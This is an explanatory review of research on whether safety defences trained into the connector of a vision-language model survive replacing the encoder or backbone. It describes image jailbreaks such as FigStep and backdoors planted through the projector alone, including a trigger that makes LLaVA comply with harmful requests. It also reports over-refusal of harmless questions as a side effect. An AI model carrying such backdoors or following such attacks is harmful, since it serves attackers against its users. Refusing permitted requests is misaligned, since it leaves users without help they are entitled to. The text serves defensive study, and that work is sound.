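# Does safety trained into a connector survive a change of encoder or language model?

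## The connector between an encoder and a language model

To build a language model that accepts images or sound as well as text, developers commonly start with a trained encoder, which turns an image or a sound into a sequence of numerical vectors, and a trained language model, called the backbone, which writes the answer. They then train a small module, the connector, to turn the encoder's vectors into vectors the backbone can process. The result is called a multimodal language model, or a vision-language model if the extra input is an image. According to Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models*, the developer of an open-source connector publishes only the connector, and whoever assembles the system downloads the encoder and the backbone from their own publishers.

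Several research groups have trained defences against harmful images into the connector, or into small modules in the same position. But developers often replace encoders and language models, and a connector kept through such a change has to work with a part it wasn't trained with. No published experiment appears to have measured safety before and after moving a defended connector, so whether the defence still works is an open question. The evidence has to come from experiments that each test part of it.

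### One image, step by step

LLaVA, a family of open vision-language models that dates from 2023, has about the simplest connector in use. Wang and colleagues write the working of such a model in one line:

y = L(C(E(x)), q)

Here x is the image, E the encoder, C the connector, L the backbone, q the user's text and y the answer.

In the seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, for example, the encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14-336, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. It divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, giving 24 rows of 24, and produces a vector of 1,024 numbers for each of the 576 patches. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, notes that LLaVA takes these vectors from the encoder's second-to-last layer.

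The connector then processes each patch vector v separately:

C(v) = W₂ φ(W₁v + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ turns 1,024 numbers into 4,096. The function φ then applies a slight nonlinear change to each of them, so the connector does not reduce to a single matrix multiplication, and W₂ turns the 4,096 results into another 4,096 numbers. W₁ has about 4.2 million entries and W₂ about 16.8 million, and the offsets b₁ and b₂ add a few thousand. Together they make up the roughly 21 million parameters that Wang and colleagues report, well under one per cent of the backbone's size.

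Before a language model processes text, it looks up a vector, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word. The connector's output vectors have 4,096 numbers because embeddings in this backbone, a model named Vicuna, have that many. The connector's 576 vectors therefore fit into the same sequence as the embeddings of the user's question, and the backbone processes them all the same way. A vector that the connector supplies in place of a word's embedding is called a soft token. Because the vocabulary is finite, the embeddings of typed text occupy only a limited set of points in the 4,096-dimensional space. A soft token can lie anywhere in that space, including at points that safety training on text alone never covers directly.

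The first LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), used a single trained matrix as its connector. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) replaced it with the two-layer version, which improved the model's multimodal abilities. The same approach has since been used with much larger language models. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) trained a connector of about 50 million parameters between a 400-million-parameter encoder and GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters. The encoder and language model were frozen, meaning that their weights did not change while the connector trained. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of exam-style questions with pictures, the combined model scored 42.3% without the images and 56.8% with them.

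These connectors all consist of one or a few matrix layers, which makes them projectors. Wang and colleagues distinguish two other designs. In a query-based connector, such as the Q-Former in the 2023 model BLIP-2, a set of trained query vectors selects and compresses information from the encoder's output, so the language model receives a fixed number of vectors regardless of the number of patches. In a cross-attention connector, such as Flamingo's, new layers inside the language model draw on the image features while the model generates text. This kind of connector is hard to treat as a separate part, because a developer who replaces the language model also removes those layers.

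### What a defence in the connector can do

An adversarial image contains small computed changes that alter the model's behaviour. One defence trains the connector to cancel those changes. Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, pass a clean image and its disturbed copy through the encoder and connector, and train the connector to shrink the squared difference between the two outputs. If the training succeeds, the language model receives nearly the same soft tokens for both images. This defence depends on the encoder, because the connector has learned how disturbances shift one encoder's features, and they may shift another encoder's features in different directions.

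Other images show something harmful without any added disturbance, and the backbone answers a question about them that it would refuse if the same content were given as text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested ten vision-language models on harmful images paired with innocuous questions, and nine refused less than 26% of the time. A connector could help by producing soft tokens that trigger the refusal the backbone already has for text.

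Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge*, tested something close to this. They left the model's weights unchanged and trained a block of 100 or 300 extra vectors, inserted between the image's soft tokens and the user's text. The block enters the backbone at the same place as a connector's output, though it is not itself a connector. Refusals of harmful image queries rose from 25% to 82% on Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, from 19% to 66% on Qwen-VL-Chat and from 8% to 52% on LLaVA-1.5. Li and colleagues attribute the order of the three models to the strength of each backbone's own text safety. Three models are weak evidence for a trend, but the explanation is plausible because such vectors can only trigger refusals that the backbone is already able to give.

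The connector can also include a classifier. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (Liu, Nie and colleagues, 2024) describes SafeVLM, which adds to LLaVA a second "safety projector" beside the ordinary one, some trained vectors, and a classification head that predicts the type and level of harm. The head was right about the type in 94% of cases and about the level in 96%. *PSA-VLM* (2024) has the same layout. The classifier's boundaries lie in the feature space of one encoder, so its output depends on that encoder. Liu and colleagues then retrained the language model to use the safety signal, so their design also depends on the language model, whereas a system that simply blocked every flagged image would not.

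All these defences are usually measured by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests or attack inputs that obtain the output the attacker wants. Against FigStep, an attack that writes the harmful request as text in an image, Lu and colleagues report a rate of 0.36 for undefended LLaVA, 0.34 with an encoder hardened against adversarial images, and 0.04 with their own method.

This number can be misleading on its own, because a model that refuses everything gets the best possible score, zero. Li and colleagues also report the false rejection rate, the share of harmless queries that the model refuses. On Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, another defence, which adds warnings to the prompt, refused 76% of the harmful queries but also 37% of the harmless ones. With the inserted vectors, the model refused 82% of the harmful queries and 0.5% of the harmless ones.

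### What counts as surviving

A developer can change the system around a trained connector in four ways. The first two are replacing the encoder and replacing the language model, and either counts as a swap if the old connector stays. The third is to keep both networks but train one of them further, which keeps the vectors the same size but may change what they represent. The fourth is to add another route into the language model, such as an audio encoder with its own connector, so that some inputs bypass the safety-trained connector.

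A connector sometimes cannot be reused unchanged after a swap, because its input and output sizes are fixed. A projector built for vectors of 1,024 numbers cannot accept vectors of 768, and its output must match the vector size the language model takes. *VPGTrans* (Zhang, Fei and colleagues, 2023) moved trained visual modules from one language model to another and reused most of each module, but not the final projector, because the dimensions did not match.

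Matching dimensions don't guarantee that a projector will work with a different encoder or language model. LLaVA's *Model Zoo*, the project's list of downloadable weights, warns that anyone who continues training a published projector must use the language model and encoder it was trained with, "otherwise, the performance will be very poor". The list has separate projectors for the 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of the same CLIP encoder, although both produce vectors of the same length.

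After a swap, the developer usually refits the connector by training it again or by training a small map attached to it. Survival without a refit is a different claim from survival after one, because without a refit the connector's old weights alone must preserve the safety behaviour. After a refit, the result depends on the data used. If the data include attacks and refusals, the developer has trained the defence again, and the fair comparison is with a new connector trained on the same data. If the data are ordinary captioned pictures, any remaining safety must have come from the old connector or the backbone.

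In the first case, a low attack success rate can be misleading. A connector paired with an encoder or language model it was not trained with may produce soft tokens that the backbone cannot interpret. The model then fails to follow harmful requests for the same reason that it fails to describe harmless images, so the attack success rate falls even though the connector provides no defense. A test of whether safety survives therefore also needs to measure performance on harmless images.

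### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the encoder's output and the backbone's input are both vectors of two numbers. The backbone refuses whenever the first number it receives is greater than 1. The encoder maps harmful images to (2, 0) and harmless ones to (0, 2), and the connector is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The model therefore refuses all harmful images and answers all harmless ones.

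Now a developer installs a new encoder that carries the same information with its two axes swapped, so harmful images give (0, 2) and harmless ones give (2, 0). With the old connector, the model answers every harmful image and refuses every harmless one, even though the connector's weights and the backbone's rule haven't changed.

A connector that swaps the two axes back, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), fixes this. The backbone then receives the same input as before, so all its old behaviour returns.

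Refitting the connector on harmless images alone may not recover that matrix. Suppose the developer trains the connector until each harmless image again arrives at the backbone as (0, 2). Harmless images now leave the encoder as (2, 0), so this training fixes the first column of the matrix as (0, 1) but places no condition on the second column, (a, b). A harmful image leaves the encoder as (0, 2) and arrives at the backbone as (2a, 2b), and the backbone refuses it only if a is greater than one half.

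In ordinary training, gradient descent changes a weight only if that weight affects the error on the training data, and the second column has no effect on harmless images. If the refit starts from the old connector, the second column therefore stays at (0, 1). Harmful images then reach the language model as (0, 2), just like harmless ones, and the model answers them.

| Encoder | Connector (rows) | Harmful image arrives as | Harmless image arrives as | Attack success rate | False rejection rate |
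|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0% | 0% |
| New | (1, 0), (0, 1), not refitted | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | 100% | 100% |
| New | (0, 1), (1, 0), exact correction | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0% | 0% |
| New | (0, 0), (1, 1), refitted on harmless images | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 100% | 0% |

The last row is the worrying one, because every test on harmless pictures would pass it.

The example overstates the difficulty because its harmless images all lie along a single line. Real harmless images vary in many directions, and if their vectors span the whole space, they fully determine a linear map fitted to them. The difficulty remains in directions where harmless images hardly vary, and for two-layer connectors, which are nonlinear and can behave differently in regions the training data do not cover.

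The example also makes refitting look easier than it is, because a real refit has no target vectors. The developer trains on captions, and quite different connectors can produce equally good captions. In *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs*, Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues (2026) trained two projectors on the same 558,000 image–caption pairs from different random starting weights. Each scored about 80 on CIDEr, a measure of caption quality. A projector with the average of their weights scored 0.7, so the two had evidently reached the same quality through incompatible solutions. These scores don't measure refusals, but they give little reason to expect a refit on ordinary pictures to recover the old connector's treatment of harmful ones.

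### When an exact correction exists

The exchange of axes is one case of a general rule. Suppose the new encoder's output is always the old output multiplied by some invertible matrix A, so that E′(x) = A E(x) for every input x. Give the model the connector C′, which first multiplies by the inverse of A and then applies the old C. Then

C′(E′(x)) = C(A⁻¹ A E(x)) = C(E(x))

and the backbone receives the same soft tokens as before. Everything downstream is unchanged, including refusals, mistakes and any hidden weaknesses. In a LLaVA-type projector the correction costs no extra parameters, since W₁A⁻¹ simply replaces W₁. A constant shift between the encoders is no obstacle either, because a change in b₁ absorbs it. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, state the same principle for any layer of a network: an invertible change of basis, with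 its inverse absorbed by the layers that follow, leaves the network's function as it was.

A corresponding rule applies when the language model changes. If the new model responds to the vector Bz exactly as the old one responded to z, the developer can multiply the connector's output by B.

The relation has to hold for every input, which includes harmful images as well as harmless ones, and adversarial images too if the defence concerns those. An attacker computes an adversarial image against a particular encoder, so two encoders that agree closely on ordinary photographs may disagree on it. The old and new vectors may also differ in length. A longer new vector can still contain everything the old one did, in which case a suitable matrix recovers it, but a shorter one will generally have lost some information.

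Theory gives some reason to look for such a relation between real encoders, but whether it exists is an empirical question. *Low-Interaction-Rank Learning* (Zhao and Li, 2026) analyses models that, like CLIP, score an image against a caption by the inner product of two vectors. If all the image vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix and the caption vectors are changed to compensate, every score stays the same. Training on scores therefore cannot determine what the individual coordinates mean. CLIP scales its vectors to length one, which limits these changes to rotations and reflections, but they still include swapping two axes, so there is no reason to expect two training runs to end up with the same axes.

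*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) gives a converse. If the data are diverse enough, models of a certain family that fit the data identically must have representations that agree up to an invertible linear map. Real models never fit identically, and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) examines models that fit almost identically.

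The measurements are encouraging for CLIP-type encoders. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) compared independently trained models from three families, CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA. A single rotation-like map and a constant shift brought one model's image vectors close to another's. A map fitted on one dataset worked on others without refitting. However, the paper studied the single final vector that each model uses to compare a whole image with a caption. LLaVA takes its 576 patch vectors from an earlier layer, so the result may not hold for them.

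The fit is much worse on the language model's side. Lee and colleagues wanted to reuse a projector trained for one language model, Kimi, as a starting point for several Qwen3 models. Using some 95,000 shared tokens, they fitted the best affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) between Kimi's embeddings and each Qwen3 model's, then folded it into the projector's last layer. On tokens held out from the fit, the squared error was 77% to 89% of the error from predicting zero for everything. They conclude that the two sets of embeddings are "far from affinely equivalent". The map gave the projector a rough initial alignment, but the projector still needed ordinary training on images.

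## A projector trained against adversarial images

Lu and colleagues' method, named ProEAT in 2025 and E²AT in a later version of the paper, is the clearest case of a defence trained into a projector. Its first stage changes only the projector. They applied it to three vision-language models but trained each separately, so they never tried a trained projector with a different encoder or backbone. Their description is detailed enough to work out roughly what such a projector learns, which gives some idea of what would happen if a developer moved it to another model.

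### What the loss rewards

Each training step has an inner part and an outer part. The inner part takes an ordinary image x and searches for a change δ to its pixels that moves the projector's output as far as possible. With E for the encoder and C for the projector, as before, the search tries to increase

D(δ) = ‖C(E(x + δ)) − C(E(x))‖²

It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase D, moves every value a small fixed amount in that direction, and repeats. No value may end up more than 8/255 from its starting point, which is eight levels on the usual colour scale of 0 to 255. A change that small is hard to see.

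The outer part then keeps the disturbed image and adjusts the projector's weights to make D smaller. The encoder stays frozen throughout.

For a projector consisting of a single matrix W, a little algebra shows the effect. Let d be the shift that the disturbance causes in the encoder's vector, so that D = ‖Wd‖². One step of gradient descent with learning rate η replaces W by

W(I − 2η d dᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. This multiplies the projector's response to d by 1 − 2η‖d‖² and leaves its response to any vector at right angles to d unchanged. If the factor is 0.9, twenty steps against the same d leave about 12% of the original response. LLaVA-1.5's projector has two layers, so the formula is only a rough guide there, but the tendency is the same: the projector stops passing on whatever lies along the directions that small disturbances exploit.

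The loss contains no term for harm or refusal, and it doesn't include the backbone. A projector that produced the same vectors for every image would make D zero, the best possible value. Lu and colleagues write the loss with both outputs coming from the projector in training, so the formula allows that solution. Taking the clean output from a frozen copy of the original projector would rule it out. But training starts from a working projector, and the accuracy figures show that this one did not collapse.

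### The results on LLaVA

Lu and colleagues tested the trained projector on LLaVA-1.5-7B with FigStep and with query-relevant images. Query-relevant images are AI-generated pictures containing keywords from a harmful request, each paired with a harmless-looking question. The last row below is for the complete method, which also trains the backbone in its second stage.

| LLaVA-1.5-7B | FigStep attack success | Query-relevant attack success | Accuracy |
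|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Robust encoder | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| Trained projector | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Trained projector and backbone | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.58 |

The projector alone cut FigStep's success by almost nine tenths and lowered accuracy by two points. Such a large effect is odd because neither attack in the comparison contains computed noise. FigStep images are plain lettering, while the first stage only trains the projector to ignore tiny changes to pixels. The projector-only comparison also leaves out adversarial images, the one kind of attack that the loss addresses directly.

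### Does the model still read the image?

The model may have become worse at reading text in images. An encoder's vectors for text presumably depend on fine detail, which adversarial perturbations also alter, so some of the information about letters could lie along the directions the projector suppresses. Attacks would then succeed less often even if the model never refused. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) tested four other models and found that attacks written into images generally succeed less often when the writing is harder to read.

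Lu and colleagues' results for different sizes of disturbance fit this account. Training with changes of up to 4/255 left FigStep's success rate at 0.23, while 8/255 lowered it to 0.04 and 16/255 to zero. They compare the largest setting to purifying the image with a diffusion model while preserving its meaning. But they measure only attack success and accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a small set of open-ended questions about images, and neither directly measures how well the model reads text in images.

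A model can lose a substantial part of its ability to read text in images while its general accuracy falls much less. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) built LLaVA models with several hardened encoders. With one called FARE, accuracy fell from 56.3% to 52.4% on OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and from 42.9% to 31.0% on TextVQA, which asks about writing in photographs.

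But this comparison also counts against the poor-reading explanation. FARE comes from the same hardening method that Lu and colleagues used for their robust encoder, which barely reduced FigStep's success. A moderate loss of reading ability is apparently not enough to make FigStep's lettering illegible, so the trained projector would have to read considerably worse than that for poor reading to explain its result. On another model, mPLUG-Owl2, hardening the encoder cut FigStep's success from 0.32 to 0.04, so the effect of hardening can vary greatly between models.

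The other possibility is that the altered soft tokens happen to trigger the backbone's own refusals. To help distinguish the two, one could test whether the defended model follows harmless instructions in FigStep's format, such as a request for a bread recipe, and count how many failed attacks ended in a refusal and how many in an irrelevant answer. Without such evidence, the fall from 0.36 to 0.04 shows that the attack stopped working, but not that the projector made the model recognise harm.

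### How much a projector can repair

The encoder limits how well a LLaVA projector can resist the attack the loss was designed for, because the projector's only information about the image is the encoder's vectors. The projector can discard directions that an attacker exploits, but it can't recover information the encoder has lost. If an adversarial picture of a dog gives the same vectors as a clean picture of a cat, any projector will give the same output for both.

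Adversarial images can greatly change the projector's outputs. Malik and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.53 between the projector's outputs for clean and adversarial images in an ordinary LLaVA model, where 1 would mean that the vectors point the same way. In their most robust model, it was about 0.95.

They also tried adversarial training on the projector and backbone of a LLaVA model with an ordinary CLIP encoder. The average captioning score on clean images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and under their strongest attack the trained model scored zero. With a robust encoder, the same training helped a little, raising the captioning score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9% to 30.2%. When they extended the adversarial training to the earlier stage, in which only the projector learns, the captioning score under attack was slightly lower, at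 42.0, and accuracy on questions was slightly higher, at 30.7%.

Malik and colleagues trained on the likelihood of the correct caption or answer, whereas ProEAT's first stage compares vectors, and they measured correct description under attack rather than harmful replies, so this isn't a replication of ProEAT. Still, their results make it doubtful that a projector can do much against strong adversarial images when the encoder beneath it is fragile. Lu and colleagues' results don't settle the matter, because they tested attacks designed around the defence on the complete method, after the backbone had also learned to refuse. In that test, the success rate of BAP, an attack that alters the image and text together, fell from 68% to 2%.

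### Training the backbone as well

ProEAT's second stage introduces refusals. Lu and colleagues took 520 harmful questions, added computed suffixes that make a model more likely to comply, and paired the questions with disturbed photographs from ImageNet, a general image collection. They now search for pixel changes that make the backbone produce a chosen harmful answer. They then train the projector and backbone together to refuse instead, and include ordinary image conversations in the training to preserve normal behaviour.

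The total loss is

L = w₁ L_normal + w₂ L_adversarial + L_reference

The two weights add up to one and follow running averages of the two losses, so the loss that has recently been larger gets more weight. The third term penalises drift from a reference model. In the 520 examples, only the text is harmful and the photographs are ordinary, so even the complete method doesn't directly train the projector to recognise harmful pictures.

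On LLaVA, the second stage stopped the query-relevant image attacks that had still succeeded after the first, but FigStep's success rate rose from 0.04 to 0.18, which suggests that the second stage did more than add protection. Joint training may have restored some of the model's ability to read text in images, which would also fit the rise in accuracy from 0.53 to 0.58, but Lu and colleagues do not test this.

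The clearest evidence of how much the projector contributes comes from Bunny, a smaller model with a SigLIP encoder and a Phi-3 backbone. Undefended, it had a FigStep rate of 0.42 and a query-relevant rate of 0.15. One pass of training without the projector stage reduced these to 0.32 and 0.05. With the projector stage, in the setting Lu and colleagues prefer, they were 0.23 and 0.02. The backbone therefore seems to account for most of the improvement on query-relevant images, and the projector stage for about half of the improvement on FigStep. The backbone also seems to account for the defence against purely textual attacks, which never pass through the projector.

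Another row of the same ablation complicates this. FigStep's success rate was 0.14 with no image-search steps, lower than the 0.23 with twenty. Without a search, the disturbed and clean images are identical and the projector loss is zero from the start, so the projector stage cannot explain the lower rate.

The numbers also vary between tables. Three tables include a LLaVA model with 57.7% accuracy. Its FigStep rate is 0.18 in one, 0.07 in another and 0.04 in the third, and its query-relevant rates, in the same order, are 0.00, 0.27 and 0.16. Differences of about ten points between settings are therefore weak evidence about any one component.

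The wording of the refusals also affects accuracy. When Lu and colleagues trained on one fixed refusal sentence, accuracy dropped to 50.5%, which they attribute partly to the model refusing legitimate requests. Training on varied refusals written by GPT-4 avoided that loss. In a demonstration with a robot arm, the defended model was told to move a bomb and apologised that it "cannot parse object positions". It did not carry out the order, but its reply described an inability to see, so a refusal can be hard to distinguish from a failure of perception.

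### Earlier evidence on the projector's share

In *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) separate the two components more cleanly, although they use a different kind of training. They collected pairs of answers to questions about images, with one answer in each pair marked as better for safety and helpfulness. They then used 30,000 examples to train LLaVA-1.5-7B to prefer the better answers, once with the projector frozen and once with it trained alongside the backbone. The encoder stayed frozen in both cases.

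On MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful questions and images, the original model had an average attack success rate of 20.54%. Training with a method called DPO lowered the rate to 1.64% when the projector was frozen and 0.60% when it was trained too, so training the backbone alone achieved about 95% of the reduction. The published percentages correspond to 168 items in each of the benchmark's four parts, or 672 in total. By that count, the model gave 11 harmful answers with the projector frozen and 4 with it trained. With PPO, a reinforcement learning method, the counts were 6 and 5.

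A larger gap appeared when GPT-4V compared the models' answers with those of the original LLaVA. Under PPO, the harm score was 19.3 with the projector frozen and 10.9 with it trained, though under DPO the two scores were within a point of each other. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that training the projector helps the model detect harmful content in images. That may be right, but they did not train a projector on its own.

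SafeVLM, which adds a second "safety projector" beside the ordinary one, comes closer to separating the safety function from the backbone. Liu and colleagues first froze the whole original model and trained the safety projector, extra vectors and a classification head on about 14,000 examples. They then froze these modules and trained the backbone to use them, on about 100,000 examples. When the finished model runs, the head's prediction also determines what safety information the system attaches to the user's text.

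Their ablation suggests that most of the safety gain comes from the classifier head. GPT-4V graded answers about pornographic images, giving safer answers higher scores. Undefended LLaVA scored 1.19, and a version with neither the head nor the extra vectors scored 1.51. Adding only the vectors gave 1.61, while adding only the head gave 7.64. The version that scored 1.51 presumably still had the safety projector and a retrained backbone. If so, the projector achieved little until a classifier made its output explicit. Liu and colleagues did not test the model without the projector, so its separate contribution is unknown. The complete model also became more cautious with harmless text, answering 76.9% of the safe questions in XSTest, a test for excessive refusal, down from 91.2%.

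### If a developer moved the projector

The complete ProEAT method reduced FigStep's success rate on all three models Lu and colleagues tested, from 0.36 to 0.18 on LLaVA, 0.42 to 0.00 on Bunny and 0.32 to 0.14 on mPLUG-Owl2. This is good evidence that the method works with more than one encoder and backbone. It is little evidence about whether a trained projector can be moved to other networks, because each projector was trained and tested with the same ones. Zhang and colleagues likewise repeated their preference training on two other models. Liu and colleagues describe their modules as adaptable to various architectures, but added them only to LLaVA in their experiments.

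The effects of a move have to be inferred from the training. Replacing the backbone should do the least damage to the results of ProEAT's first stage, because that stage's loss does not involve a backbone. Suppose the developer keeps the encoder and projector and adds a matrix B to translate the soft tokens for the new model. If the old outputs for a clean and a disturbed image differ by a vector e, the new ones differ by Be, which is small if e is small and B does not stretch it much. The resistance to noise would therefore largely carry over, as would any loss of reading ability. Refusals learned in the second stage would be lost to the extent that they are stored in the old backbone's weights. SafeVLM would have to repeat its second stage with the new backbone before that backbone could use the safety vectors as intended.

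A new encoder is a harder case for both designs. ProEAT's projector suppresses directions in which the old encoder was easy to disturb. Unless the two encoders are related by a map that also holds for adversarial images, those directions may carry useful information in the new encoder's vectors, while the new encoder's own weak directions pass through at full strength. Refitting the projector on ordinary captions would not reliably help, because the caption loss rewards restoring any suppressed information that improves a description and does not penalize sensitivity to noise. If the projector had lowered FigStep's success by making text in images harder to read, and the captions included that text, refitting would tend to restore the model's ability to read it and make the attack more successful again.

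## Refusals and hidden triggers learned by a projector alone

ProEAT's first stage trains only the projector, but its loss contains no refusals, so it doesn't show whether a projector can learn to make a model refuse while the encoder and backbone stay frozen. The best evidence comes from research on backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a mark on the image. An attacker who controls part of the training data can plant a backdoor by pairing marked images with the desired answer. *ProjLens* (2026) reports four backdoors planted by training only a projector. One experiment also measured how the model handled harmful requests without a trigger, which comes closer to testing a defence.

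### Four planted behaviours

The researchers used LLaVA-1.5-7B and added one altered example for every ten clean ones. They then measured how often the trigger worked and tested the model on two general benchmarks. POPE contains questions about whether particular objects appear in an image, and MathVista contains math problems with pictures.

| Behaviour with the trigger | Trigger | Success rate | POPE | MathVista |
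|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 80.2 | 24.3 |
| Refuses an ordinary question | Noise over the whole image | 91.8% | 80.9 | 21.9 |
| Adds a fixed sentence to a caption | Coloured patch | 98.3% | 79.2 | 23.9 |
| Describes a different picture | Icon | 97.0% | 82.2 | 23.9 |
| Complies with a harmful request | Oil-painting style | 82.0% | 62.5 | 17.7 |

The original model showed none of these behaviours on the same triggered images. The projector also learned from the clean examples, raising accuracy on ordinary questions without the trigger from 57.9% to 66.7% in the first experiment. A projector can evidently learn a good deal of new behaviour, and other studies support this. Wang and colleagues planted a backdoor in the connector alone in three other models, one with a query-based connector. Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff (2026), in *Projector Is All You Train*, found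 that training only the projector was enough to adapt language models to 3D input.

### Refusals without a trigger

The last experiment in the table matters most for safety. On harmful requests without the trigger, changing only the projector raised the share of harmless replies from 25.00% to 99.22%.

*ProjLens* doesn't specify which replies the researchers paired with these untriggered requests, but refusals are by far the most likely. The four behaviours come from *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark for such attacks, whose researchers trained the model to refuse every harmful request that lacked the trigger. In *ProjLens*, the average per-token probability of the intended reply to an untriggered request also rose from 9.7% to 76.3%. If the intended replies had been harmful, it would be hard to explain why almost all the model's replies became harmless. *ProjLens* therefore appears to have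 directly measured a projector learning to make a frozen backbone refuse.

It is less clear what counts as a harmless reply. The original model gave harmful replies to 75% of the untriggered requests but had a 0% success rate on triggered ones, so the two figures must use different criteria. The success rate probably counts replies that start with the planted opening words, as in *BackdoorVLM*. The harmless replies could include irrelevant or confused answers as well as refusals. The requests seem to come from the same benchmark as the training examples, and *ProjLens* has no results for other collections of harmful requests.

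The projector can't classify the request, because the text bypasses it. It may have learned to detect the kind of image that accompanies harmful requests in this benchmark. Or it may shift every image's representation somewhat towards refusal, so that the backbone now refuses requests it previously came close to refusing. According to *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026), components that handle images may push harmless inputs towards refusal too.

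The benchmark scores fit the second explanation. Half of POPE's questions have the answer "yes" and half "no", so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. If the reported score is accuracy, the model lost almost 60% of its advantage over guessing when it fell from 80.2 to 62.5. Its MathVista score fell by more than a quarter. But *ProjLens* doesn't report how many of the wrong answers were refusals, so the training may instead have damaged the model's ability to interpret images.

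The loss of accuracy on ordinary questions may come from the training data rather than from the refusals themselves. *BackdoorVLM* mixed its altered examples with 20,000 ordinary ones and trained LLaVA's projector and backbone together. In most versions of the experiment, harmful replies without a trigger fell from 35.6% to zero, while accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 76.7% to about 75%. The paper also reports training parts of the model separately, with a larger share of altered examples. Training the encoder alone reduced harmful replies without the trigger to 0.6%, and training the backbone alone reduced them to 0.4%. The projector is evidently one of several places where a developer can put such behaviour.

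### Safety training without triggers

Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, tested a gentler intervention that needs no triggers or harmful examples. A LLaVA projector normally produces soft tokens that lie far from the embeddings of text. While training the projector on captioned pictures, they added a penalty to the usual caption loss:

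L = L_caption + α · average of ‖sᵢ − tⱼ‖²

Here the average is over every pair of a soft token sᵢ and a caption embedding tⱼ, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is meant to make image inputs more text-like so that the backbone's existing refusals work better on them.

After the usual second stage of training, which also changes the language model, the average rate of unsafe replies across seven tests fell from 50.4% to 44.8%. On harmful requests paired with related photographs from the web, it fell from 68.3% to 52.0%, but on FigStep it barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%. The text-only backbone averaged 12.4%, so most of the gap between it and the multimodal model remained. The penalty reduced the average score on general benchmarks by about one point. These results support the idea that ordinary projector training can affect safety, but the effect on LLaVA was much smaller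 than the change in *ProjLens*.

*PSA-VLM* reports a larger gain from explicit safety training. With the encoder and backbone frozen, training the safety projector, extra vectors and classifier raised LLaVA-7B's average safety score from 6.39 to 8.18 out of 10. Training the backbone as well added only 0.08. As with SafeVLM, though, the classifier probably accounts for much of the gain.

### Where the planted behaviour is stored

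To find where the projector stored the backdoors, the *ProjLens* researchers subtracted each layer's original weights from its trained weights. They then used singular value decomposition to write the difference as a sum:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term measures how far the input vector extends along the direction v, multiplies that by σ, and adds that much of the direction u to the output. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest by σ, and a matrix that is the sum of only a few of them has low rank.

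The largest term accounted for just under half of the whole change in the harmful-request experiment and about a fifth in the others, measured by the sum of squared weights, so the whole change was not low-rank. The researchers also found no individual neurons in the projector that responded only to the trigger. Yet removing one or two terms from one layer sometimes disabled a backdoor. The table gives the relevant score for each experiment, with CIDEr again measuring caption quality.

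| Planted behaviour and score | No trigger | Trigger | Trigger, largest first-layer term removed | Trigger, largest second-layer term removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal: accuracy | 66.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | 65.6% |
| Added sentence: CIDEr | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Different picture: CIDEr | 0.95 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Harmful compliance: harmless replies | 99.2% | 28.9% | 86.9% | 37.9% |

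Removing the two largest terms from either layer restored accuracy in the refusal experiment to 70.5%. This worked much less well for captioning, where removing up to five terms from one layer never raised either CIDEr score above 0.42. The low-rank account therefore fits the planted refusal and the harmful compliance better than the other two behaviours.

The harmful-request result suggests that the projector stored its ordinary refusals at least partly apart from the backdoor. Undoing the whole change in both layers would restore the original model, which gave harmless replies to only 25% of untriggered requests. But removing one term from the first layer left 86.9% of replies harmless even with the trigger. Removing five terms lowered this to 76.0%, which is consistent with the later terms holding some of the learned refusals. The evidence is indirect because a damaged projector could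 also make replies harmless by making them incoherent.

For the planted refusal, the researchers also did the reverse and added terms of the change to the original projector. One term per layer had no effect, but three per layer made the trigger work 75.4% of the time, and the best combination reached 89.1%. Three terms per layer amount to about 40,000 numbers, or 0.2% of the projector's 21 million parameters.

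### A shift in one direction

The researchers next compared the old and new projectors' outputs for the same image. Most of the difference was a shift in a single direction, by a different amount for each of the 576 soft tokens. The direction was nearly the same for images with and without the trigger, with an average cosine similarity of 0.92 in the refusal experiment and above 0.99 in the other three. In the refusal experiment, the tokens closest to this direction in the backbone's vocabulary included "I", "m" and "given", which all occur in the planted refusal sentence.

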